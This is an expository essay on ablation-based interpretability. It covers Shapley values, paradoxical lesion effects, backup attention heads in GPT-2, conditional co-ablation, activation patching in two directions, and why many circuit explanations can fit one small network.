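Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, credit the use of Shapley values for removal experiments to a 2004 paper by Keinan and others. That paper applied them to a model of lamprey swimming and to experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling. Kaufman and colleagues extended the approach to gene deletions in yeast and to the worm *C. elegans*, whose sensory neurons other researchers had destroyed with a laser.

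The worm study covered eight pairs of neurons, which have 256 combinations of intact and destroyed pairs. Experiments had tested only 31 of these, so Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the worm's behaviour for the rest. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in experiments left out of its training. The Shapley values therefore depend partly on predicted behaviour. With an artificial network, the experimenter can test the missing combinations instead of predicting their results.

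The ASE pair of neurons was the most important for steering the worm towards attractive chemicals, while the ASH pair had a negative value. For three of the four chemicals, each pair contributed less when the other was intact, which Kaufman and colleagues interpreted as mutual suppression. In the notation used here, that is a positive interaction, the same sign as for backup. For example, the network y = ReLU(a − h), with a and h both 1, outputs 0 when intact. Removing h raises the output to 1, while removing a or both units leaves it at 0, so I is 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. The interaction is positive because the suppressed unit is useful. In the earlier example the suppressed unit was harmful, so the interaction was negative.

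Calculating a Shapley value exactly requires testing all 2^n combinations of a network's n units. For larger networks, researchers pick orders of the units at random and average each unit's contribution over them. In the backup pair, p adds 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so the standard error of its estimated value is about 0.05 with 100 sampled orders and 0.016 with 1,000. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes sampling as suitable for networks of up to about 100 elements. Dixit and colleagues have since sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 "expert" components in the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

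### When a second removal restores a function

Neuroscientists knew of cases like the suppression pair long before they had artificial networks to test. In 1966 James Sprague reported on cats that had lost much of the visual cortex on one side of the brain and no longer responded to visual stimuli on the opposite side. When he then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the undamaged side, the cats partly recovered their sight. As *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* explains, Sprague thought that this colliculus had been inhibiting the one on the damaged side, and that removing it ended the inhibition. *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuospatial function* mentions several explanations but also treats reduced inhibition as the most notable.

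Zavaglia and colleagues describe this as one of many "paradoxical lesion effects", in which further damage restores an impaired function to normal or damage makes someone better at a task than healthy people. They conclude that, strictly speaking, inferring what each brain region contributes requires testing every combination of intact and injured regions.

*A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* reports that interfering with one side of the brain caused a visual bias in rodents, and that activating inhibitory neurons on both sides reversed it. The study could not rule out that other brain regions had compensated. In an artificial network with fixed weights, any recovery has to come from the remaining connections.

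### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag found a paradoxical lesion effect in an artificial network and traced its cause. They did the study partly because removing a microprocessor's transistors one at a time had given misleading results. They wanted to know what removing combinations of units would add, in a network small enough to examine closely.

Their network played Space Invaders, a game in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons were inputs, labelled with negative numbers, and six were outputs, one for each possible action. A separate network compressed each frame into six numbers, and the inputs carried these numbers for two frames because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving.

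An evolutionary algorithm had produced the network by repeatedly altering connections and weights and keeping the best players. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. The network played weakly, but its score did depend on what it had learned, since feeding it noise instead of the game cut the score to 175 and shuffling its weights cut it to 129.

Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed every neuron and every connection one at a time. They removed a neuron by disabling all its connections, and scored each damaged network over 512 trials of 16 games. Among the neurons, removing input −1 or input −9 did the most damage, and most other removals made little difference. Removing input −5 or output 4 improved the score, even though output 4 was one of the intact network's most frequent actions.

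They then estimated Shapley values by removing many combinations. The two methods gave very different accounts of neuron 0 and its connections:

| What they removed | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections | Almost none | Highest of all the neurons |
| The connection from neuron 0 to itself | The most damage of any removal | Large and positive |
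| The connection from −4 to neuron 0 | Almost none | Large and negative |

The first two rows look contradictory. Removing neuron 0 removes its connection to itself and ten others, yet it does less damage than removing the self-connection alone. This happens because the self-connection mattered due to one of the other ten connections, and removing the neuron removes that connection too.

Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". Input −4 raised its activity, and its inhibitory self-connection pushed it back down. In the intact network, this kept neuron 0's activity below that of the other outputs, so the player kept moving and firing. Output 4 depended heavily on input −1, which tended to be low when −4 was high.

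Without the self-connection, nothing kept neuron 0's activity low. Whenever −1 weakened, output 4 weakened too, while −4 drove neuron 0 higher. The network then selected "no action", so the player stood still and lost points. When Fakhar and Hilgetag also removed the connection from −4, neuron 0 stayed low even without its self-connection, and the score recovered. Removing neuron 0 altogether was harmless because it removed both the self-connection and the input from −4.

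This is the suppression network with different labels. The connection from −4 corresponds to c, and the self-connection to d. Removing d alone damages the output, removing c alone has no effect, and removing both restores the output. The Shapley values also have the signs expected from the small example, negative for c and positive for d.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured interactions between pairs of connections. This pair stood out with a strong positive value, which they called "net-synergy". Their sign is the opposite of I, because they compare what two elements contribute together with what each contributes when the other is missing. With only two units, that comparison is:

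[v(ij) − v(none)] − [v(i) − v(none)] − [v(j) − v(none)] = −I

For c and d, the measure gives (1 − 1) − (0 − 1) − (1 − 1) = +1, whereas I = −1. In a larger network, the measure also averages over which other elements are present, so it isn't exactly −I for the intact network.

For each single removal, Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated how much it changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Removals that changed the correlations more also tended to damage play more, but the changes showed no such relationship with the Shapley values. Both measurements came from removing one element at a time, so neither could detect an effect that appears only when two are missing. Their agreement therefore doesn't confirm that the single removals found the key units, though an experimenter could easily have read it that way.

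### How strong the evidence is

The explanation for the two connections is convincing because it doesn't depend on the Shapley estimates. The scores match its predictions for removing one or both connections, and the recorded activity also shows neuron 0 taking over when its self-connection is removed.

The ranking of all the neurons and connections is less certain. An exact calculation for the 19 neurons would need 524,288 combinations, but Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons, which involve at most 19,000. They also sampled 1,000 orderings of the 51 connections, which have about 2 × 10^15 combinations. Chance affected the individual scores much more than it did for single removals, because they averaged only 16 games for each sampled combination, compared with 512 trials of 16 games for each single removal.

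They report that 1,000 orders gave results consistent with those from larger samples. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* likewise found a correlation of 1 between estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 orders, though for different networks. So sampling error is probably not the main weakness of the single-element values.

The pair interactions are less certain. To save computing time, Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 orders for each element, and they looked for paradoxical effects only among pairs whose interaction was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this threshold was arbitrary and directly affects how many they found. The pair involving neuron 0 was the strongest and had independent support, but the number of weaker cases is not a reliable estimate of how common the effect is.

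The results also come from a single network, the highest scorer from 32 runs of the evolutionary algorithm. Fakhar and Hilgetag note that its solution was wasteful, since evolution could have removed the connection from −4 instead of adding a self-connection to cancel it. Networks trained in the usual way, by gradual changes to the weights, might arrive at such solutions more or less often. The experiment shows that removing one element at a time can be misleading in a 19-neuron network, but not how often it would be in larger networks.

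Suppression explains the values of the two connections, but not why neuron 0 as a whole had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. Removing the neuron removes both the harmful input and what suppresses it, so by the same reasoning its removal should usually be harmless. Neuron 0 must be useful when some other combination of neurons is missing, but the traced mechanism doesn't show which.

Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single removals alongside other methods to test a specific hypothesis about a unit, and relying less on single removals to map which units perform a function.

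### What a Shapley value leaves out

A Shapley value takes interactions into account but doesn't show what they are. Each unit in the backup pair gets 0.5. Each unit in the mutual-need pair also gets 0.5, because whichever of e and f returns first adds 0 and whichever returns second adds 1. Yet we can delete either p or b alone without losing anything, while deleting either e or f destroys the output.

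A unit that never affects the output gets a value of zero, but so does a unit that raises the output by 0.5 in half of the orders and lowers it by 0.5 in the rest. Dixit and colleagues point out that individual values can't show whether two neurons overlap or depend on each other, and suggest also measuring interactions between pairs.

The average also gives a lot of weight to badly damaged networks. A unit's single effect is what it adds when it is restored last, after all the others. That happens in only one of every 19 orders in a network of 19 neurons, and in one of every 51 with 51 connections. The rest of the average comes from networks with at least one other part missing, and often most of them. The behavior of such networks may have little to do with normal operation. The single effect is still the right measure of what the intact network would lose without a unit, but it is not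 the unit's total contribution.

Shapley values can still help identify which units matter as a group. Dixit and colleagues trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then ranked the neurons by Shapley value. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the top 40 neurons reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the bottom 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%, which suggests that recognition depended on more neurons. Ranking neurons by the effect of removing each one alone might have picked out many of the same neurons, particularly where few of them interacted.

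The value also doesn't show how a unit does its job. The Space Invaders values pointed to two connections, but to explain why the player stopped moving, Fakhar and Hilgetag still had to record the neurons' activity, check which action neuron 0 stood for and remove the two connections together.

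## Testing combinations in larger models

The Space Invaders network has 19 neurons, so removing every possible combination of them would take 524,288 runs. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and about 2 × 10^43 combinations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing each of the 144 heads once, on 48 prompts, took 2.9 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per removal. At that speed, the larger combinations would take:

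| Heads removed together | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 2.9 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
| 4 | About 17 million | 4 days |
| 5 | About 481 million | 16 weeks |
| Any number | About 2 × 10^43 | About 10^34 years |

Testing all pairs and triples of heads is therefore feasible in GPT-2 small. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and each removal takes about 0.18 seconds. Testing its 523,776 pairs of heads would take about a day, and testing its 178 million triples would take about a year. Testing every pair of its 458,752 neurons would take almost 600 years.

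### Why no shortcut is known for every network

A clever algorithm might find the important combinations without trying them all. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives reasons to doubt that one algorithm could do this for every network. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied ReLU networks with on/off inputs and a yes/no output. They proved that three questions about the inputs are hard:

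- Can flipping at most k inputs change the network's answer?
- Do some k or fewer inputs guarantee the answer by themselves, whatever values the others take?
- With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others produce a "yes"?

The first question is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed answer quickly by flipping those inputs and running the network once, but nobody knows a method that finds the answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The second is harder because nobody knows a quick way even to check a proposed set of inputs. Theorists believe the third, a counting problem, is harder again.

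In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard it is to find circuits. A construction shows why the difficulty carries over from inputs to units. Suppose the first layer of a network only copies the inputs, and every input is currently 1. (If an input is 0, we can swap the meanings of 0 and 1 for that input and adjust the next layer's weights to match.) Removing a copying unit, by setting its output to 0, then has the same effect as flipping its input. A method that always quickly found the smallest group of copying units whose removal changes the answer would therefore also quickly find the smallest group of inputs whose flipping changes it.

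Proofs of this kind concern the hardest networks of a given size, including any that someone could build to encode a difficult puzzle. Training may rarely produce such networks. Adler and colleagues, for example, used 120 comparisons to read pairs of inputs from a trained network's weights. The proofs also don't affect searches limited to two or three units, because the number of pairs and triples grows much more slowly than the number of subsets. But anyone who uses a fast search needs separate evidence that it works on their network.

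### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The standard example of backup in a language model comes from the John-and-Mary task, in which the model should continue with the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this ability in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 heads. Three of them, the "name movers", help write "Mary" to the output, and another eight are backup name movers.

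In the intact model, the logit difference in favour of the right name is 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowers this by only 0.28, because the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise protects the answer, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their values from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups had masked a loss about twice the size of the original 0.28 drop.

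The joint effect of all eleven heads, 1.9 times the sum of their single effects, is easy to measure once someone knows which heads to remove. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, researchers originally found the backups by guessing what the heads did and removing combinations based on those guesses, which doesn't scale.

### Ranking units by how much their effect grows

Conditional co-ablation, the method that gives the paper its name, looks for backups without testing every combination. It has five steps.

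1. Choose a set of units that already seem to matter, such as the three name movers. All other units are candidates.
2. Run the intact model, then run it with each candidate removed alone. Record how far the outputs move.
3. Remove the chosen set and run the model again. This output is the new reference.
4. With the chosen set still missing, remove each candidate as well. Record how far the outputs move from the new reference.
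5. Subtract each candidate's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

growth = (size of effect with the set removed) − (size of effect with the set present)

The test requires two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. Testing the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small took 284 runs and 5.7 seconds. Testing Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes.

To measure how far the outputs move, the method calculates the variance of the changes in all the tokens' logits, giving more weight to tokens with higher probability in the intact model. This doesn't require the correct answer. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, because it leaves the model's probabilities the same.

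The change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the chosen set. With three name movers, there are seven such interactions: three between pairs of units, three among three units and one among all four. Measuring them separately would take eight runs per candidate instead of two. The two runs give only the sum, in which positive and negative interactions can cancel.

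The two-unit networks from the previous section show what the ranking can detect:

| Network | Removed first | Candidate | Size of effect before | Size of effect after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | p | b | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Mutual need | e | f | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Suppression | d | c | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The method correctly gives b a high score and f a low one. But c gets the same score as b, although c is the opposite of a backup. Once d is gone, removing c raises the output instead of lowering it. The two scores match because the method records only the size of the change.

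Freezing the candidate at its value in the intact network, as in the test of the GPT-2 backups, distinguishes the two cases. When p is missing, freezing b at 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so b was doing the repair. When d is missing, freezing c at 1 changes nothing, because c was already at 1. Freezing also distinguishes a unit that takes over from a duplicate that was already active. A high score is best treated as a reason to run this second test.

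### How well the ranking works

On the name-completion task, the method achieved an AUC of 0.941. This means it ranks a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model alone | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
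| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Growth, after removing a different set that does similar damage | 0.40 |

The last row is an important control. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in how much damage their removal did, how far it moved the outputs and how deep they were in the model. None of the 16 best matches exposed the backups when removed, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

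Scores from the intact model also cannot always distinguish a redundant unit from an unconnected one. In the earlier example, p and q are both active and either one is enough, so removing q alone or changing it slightly has no effect. An unconnected unit with the same activation would give the same results. The paper proves that no score based on each unit's activation, gradient and single effect in the intact model can separate such cases.

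Even with an AUC of 0.941, on average about eight of the 133 heads that are not documented backups rank above a given backup. Ranking heads instead by how often they are active together gave a similar AUC of 0.93, but removing the heads it selected was a poorer match for removing the real backups. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the right name did better, at 0.971, but requires knowing which output to look at.

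The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The paper used freezing to measure how much repair each head did in twelve more cases. The ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. On eight other models, the method chose heads to complete circuits for continuing repeated text. Its choices beat random heads in all eight, but beat the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

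The experimenter must also supply the first set of units to remove, and if that set is incomplete, the method can miss the units it is meant to find. Suppose any one of three units is enough to produce the output. If the experimenter removes only the first, either of the other two can still produce the output alone, so removing just one of them has no effect, as was true before the first was removed. The third unit's effect appears only once the other two are gone. In GPT-2 small, earlier research had already identified all three name movers. For a new behaviour, the experimenter would first have to find the main units by some other method.

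### Patching in two directions

The effect of patching a unit also depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain why the two directions of activation patching can give different results.

Take a clean prompt, on which the model does well, and a corrupted one, on which it does badly. Let Y(rest, unit) be the output when the network runs on the first prompt named in the brackets while the unit has its value from the second. There are two ways to measure the unit's effect:

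effect in a clean run = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

effect in a corrupted run = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The first is what the model loses, and the second is what it regains. Their difference is the interaction between the unit and everything that bypasses it:

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Every unit in a transformer has such a bypass, because the shared stream carries information around it to later layers. For a small example, let m be the unit and r the rest of the network, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

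| Output | Effect in clean run | Effect in corrupted run | INT | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m + r | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(m + r − 1), which needs both | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − m − r), for which either is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column gives the interaction I from the previous section, with r treated as a second unit and the corrupted values as replacements. INT always has the opposite sign to I, so a negative INT suggests backup, whereas a negative I would suggest mutual need. The signs are easy to confuse because the same paper also defines a term for two patched units, and that term has the same sign as I.

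Patching a head during a clean run, the more common choice, underestimates GPT-2's backup name movers, because the main name movers are still working. In a corrupted run, the effect is close to zero for heads such as the "duplicate token" heads, whose contribution depends on other heads being active at the same time. Neither ranking is complete, so it makes sense to measure both effects, which takes 290 runs per pair of prompts for all 144 heads.

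### When the two directions agree

To see how much the choice matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every head by both measurements and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The results depended heavily on how much the prompts differed:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
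| Name completion | The names swap | 0.919 |
| Name completion | The names change and none repeats | 0.509 |
| Completing a later year | Larger changes | 0.513 |
| Name completion, GPT-2 medium | The names change and none repeats | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year, GPT-2 XL | Larger changes | 0.10 |

At a correlation of 0.10, someone who patched in one direction would pick largely different heads from someone who patched in the other.

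INT is zero if switching prompts doesn't change the unit, or doesn't change anything that bypasses it. It is also zero if the effects of the unit and the bypass on the output are additive over the range between the two prompts. Otherwise, for a smooth output, its size depends on the product of three quantities: how much the unit changes, how much the bypass changes, and how sharply the output curves between the two states.

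For example, if the output is m × r, and m and r are both 1 on the clean prompt and 1 − d on the corrupted one, then the unit's effect in a clean run is d and INT is d². When the prompts become ten times more similar, with d falling from 1 to 0.1, the effect falls from 1 to 0.1 but INT falls from 1 to 0.01. This faster drop in INT helps explain the high correlations in the first two rows.

Similar prompts therefore make the measurement more consistent, but the units still depend on each other. The output m × r needs both m and r whatever the value of d. An experimenter who uses very similar prompts could easily miss this dependence.

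The choice of model can hide interactions too. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, because they then know the true circuit. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every unit and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect.

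Tracr stores each of a program's variables separately, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so patching one variable usually doesn't change how the others affect the output. Tests on these models therefore largely leave out cases where units back each other up or work only together, and a method that finds the right circuit in them may do worse on a trained model.

### Every subset of a small group

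Exhaustive testing becomes possible even in a large model if an experimenter first narrows the search to a handful of units. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they multiplied every neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate its influence on the model's top prediction. They then grouped neurons that were repeatedly influential on the same prompts.

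One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Without these neurons, the model's top choice after "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial". Shilov and colleagues measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's next-word probabilities are unchanged and grows as they change more. On random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed little.

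Six neurons have only 64 subsets, so Shilov and colleagues tested them all on 100 prompts:

| Neurons of the group that remain | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
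| None | 4.56 |

Removing all six together raises the divergence by 4.50. Removing any one of them raises it by 0.01 at most, so the six single effects add up to no more than about 0.06, and single removals alone would suggest that none of the six matters. The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect by itself but adds little to the group's effect, because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can together produce most of that effect.

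Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", but it isn't a general rule. They also tested every subset of three other groups, one of which contains seven neurons that help copy a name from earlier in the text. Removing just one of those neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Shilov and colleagues ran the 64 tests after zeroing nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, keeping only four that are influential on most kinds of text. The table therefore shows how the six neurons compensate for one another's removal when few other neurons in those layers can. In the intact model, other neurons might also compensate, or they might push the model further from its original prediction, as some of GPT-2's heads did after the name-completion circuit was removed. The tests on random prompts hint at the second possibility, since removing only the six neurons gave a median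 divergence of 4.99, while removing almost all the neurons in their layers gave 3.15.

The results also depend on how the groups were selected. The 100 prompts were all ones where the group had already passed tests of its importance. A neuron that is dormant in the intact model has no estimated influence, so this search could not have included it. Across all the groups it found, the method explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. Groups can have up to 128 neurons, so testing every subset of the largest ones is still impossible.

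Another approach is to test one well-chosen set for each prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ranked the components of a model the size of GPT-2 small by how much each one raised or lowered the score of the predicted word. Removing 13 components changed the prediction, while removing 13 random ones did not. Eight components were enough to produce the prediction when every other component at that position in the text was set to zero, whereas eight random ones failed in all 115 attempts. These tests show that a small set can carry a prediction, but they reveal little about how its members interact. They also leave all earlier positions in the text untouched, so the eight components still depend on what the rest of the model computed there.

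### Pairs and triples in a model of cells

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed combinations of units from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The units were values from a sparse autoencoder. One layer has 4,065 active units, which form about 11 billion triples, so Kendiukhov chose eight, mostly of units with related biological functions. For each triple, he tested all seven possible removals (each unit alone, each pair, and all three) on 200 cells and measured the effect on units in a later layer.

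The joint effect of removing three units was about 0.59 times the sum of their individual effects. The ratio was 0.74 in an earlier study of 20 pairs. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements.

Kendiukhov takes the low ratios as evidence of massive redundancy, and the lack of larger joint effects as evidence that the model has no mechanisms that need several units at once. The small networks in the previous section suggest nearly the opposite. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the individual effects for the backup pair, but was only half the sum for the mutual-need pair and a third of it when three units were all necessary. We would therefore expect ratios below 1 from units that need each other or form a chain. The results are better evidence that few of the tested units backed each other up.

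The way the study measured effects could also explain part of the shortfall. For single units, it used Cohen's d, which divides an average change by a standard deviation. Suppose it used the same measure for combinations, dividing by the standard deviation of the change itself. If each unit's effect had the same size and varied independently from cell to cell, the ratio would be 1/√2 = 0.71 for pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for triples, even if the changes added up exactly. Those values are close to the reported ones. Comparing the average changes directly would show whether the units interact.

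### Removing a direction instead of a unit

All the experiments so far remove whole units, but a feature can be spread across so many units that no small group matters much. Suppose 100 units have the same activation f and the output is their average. Removing one unit lowers the output by only 1%, even though no other unit is acting as a backup. The 100 single effects add up to the full output, so every interaction is zero and testing pairs would add no information.

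Removing the feature itself means removing its direction, the combination of units that represents it. If h is the list of activations and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

Here h · d multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which measures how much of the direction is present. In the example, every entry of d is 0.1. The sum is 100 × 0.1 × f = 10f, so the formula subtracts 10f × 0.1 = f from every unit and the output falls to zero. Anything the units represent at right angles to d stays the same.

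*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compared the two kinds of removal in a language model with 125 million parameters. Unusually, some of the model's units explicitly compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing this unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, the usual unit for a language model's loss.

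Removing the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction, and the damage was 1.6 times as large at function words. For a unit that tracked sentence boundaries, removing the corresponding direction did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one. Oskin concludes that removing single units will systematically understate how much the model uses a feature when many units carry it.

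The conclusion is plausible, but the ratios don't show how large the damage was. A random direction may contain very little of the layer's activity, so removing it could do almost no damage, and 148 times that might still be small. A stricter control would remove a random direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along the tested direction. The evidence also comes from only one model, which has an uncommon design.

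The same model shows some interaction beyond simple spreading. Removing the logical units in all twelve layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to only about 3.5. But removing an equal number of ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63, so most of the damage wasn't specific to the logical units.

Removing a direction can also weaken other features whose directions overlap with it. If the directions of two features are 60 degrees apart, removing one also removes a quarter of the other feature's signal, measured along that feature's own direction. In a network that stores many features in superposition, the measured damage may therefore include damage to features the experimenter did not intend to remove. The experimenter also has to know the direction beforehand, just as conditional co-ablation requires a first set of units.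 Oskin took the directions from units whose responses he had already examined.

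## When exhaustive search finds many explanations

Even with unlimited computing time, testing everything might not settle how a network works, because several explanations can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability, much as a statistical model is "identifiable" if only one set of parameter values fits the data. They used networks small enough to list the candidate explanations.

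The main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. An explanation has to include an algorithm, built from logic gates such as AND and OR, and the location of each gate in the network.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

In the circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running the circuit on its own. They called a circuit perfect if it made no errors on the XOR test data. The network contained 85 perfect circuits.

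They then interpreted each perfect circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates that fitted each unit's activations. Fitting a gate means choosing a cut-off and treating activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0. Often more than one cut-off is possible. For example, the earlier unit ReLU(x1 + x2), which outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, is an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.5 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 1.5. The choice has to be consistent with the next layer, which rules out some readings. Even so, the circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

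The algorithm-first search starts from a formula, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and tries to locate its gates in the network. Méloux and colleagues assigned each intermediate gate to various sets of units and tested every assignment by activation patching. Suppose "A or B" is assigned to one unit. The experimenter runs the network on input 01 but replaces that unit's activation with the one it had on input 00, where "A or B" is 0. Setting "A or B" to 0 in the formula changes the answer from 1 to 0, so if the assignment is correct, the network's output should also change to 0.

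An assignment, or mapping, is perfect if the network and the formula agree for every gate and all 16 pairs of inputs. A perfect mapping counts as minimal here if it is not just a restricted version of another perfect one. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula.

They repeated both searches on networks with different random starting weights and between two and five units in each hidden layer:

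| Units per hidden layer | Connections | Subsets of connections | Median explanations, circuit first | Median explanations, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians leave out networks where a search found nothing. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's components. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

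Training a network on several gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations per gate. Beyond four, the change was not statistically significant. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction because a network trained on more gates should use its units more efficiently.

Other changes to training did not solve the problem. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so the ambiguity isn't just a result of imperfect training.

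Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, followed by a small section with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. They could list circuits only for the small section, and found 3,209 valid ones. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

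### Why so many explanations fit

Matching the right output on a few inputs is weak evidence about what happens inside a network. XOR has only four input combinations, regardless of the network's size. Going from two to five units per layer multiplies the number of subsets of connections by about a billion, but each subset still has to produce only four correct outputs.

A circuit can also pass because of the deletions themselves. The backup network from earlier, where p = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − p) and y = p + b, shows how. It has five connections. Leaving out circuits with dead ends, four circuits give the right output:

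| Connections kept | p when x = 1 | b when x = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to p, p to y | 1 | Deleted | 1 |
| x to b, b to y | Deleted | 1 | 1 |
| All except x to b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All five | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit in the second row consists of the unit b, which is always 0 in the intact network. It works only because deleting p lets b become active. Running a circuit alone therefore tests whether it can reproduce the network's output without the other units, not whether the intact network uses it. Testing more inputs would not rule this circuit out, since all four circuits match the intact network for every value of x. Recording b in the intact network would show that it is always 0.

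### How different the explanations are

The large counts overstate the disagreement, because some of the explanations are the same one in different words. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found perfect mappings for four. One was "not (A and B), and (A or B)". Another was "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", which is equivalent. In both, the same unit registers whether A and B are both on, and the only difference is whether that state is labeled 1 or 0. The other two formulas are also rewordings of each other.

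Other differences come from reducing graded activations to two values. One circuit in the same network had 24 readings. Twelve treated one unit as "not both inputs" and its neighbour as "neither input", and the other twelve swapped the labels. The cut-offs show that both units were most active with both inputs off, less active with one on, and least active with both on. A response table with the actual activations would describe each unit without requiring a label.

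However, some of the ambiguity is real. The formulas allow "A or B" to be located in either of two first-layer units, and these are different claims about the network.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that having several explanations isn't a problem, because an explanation only has to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

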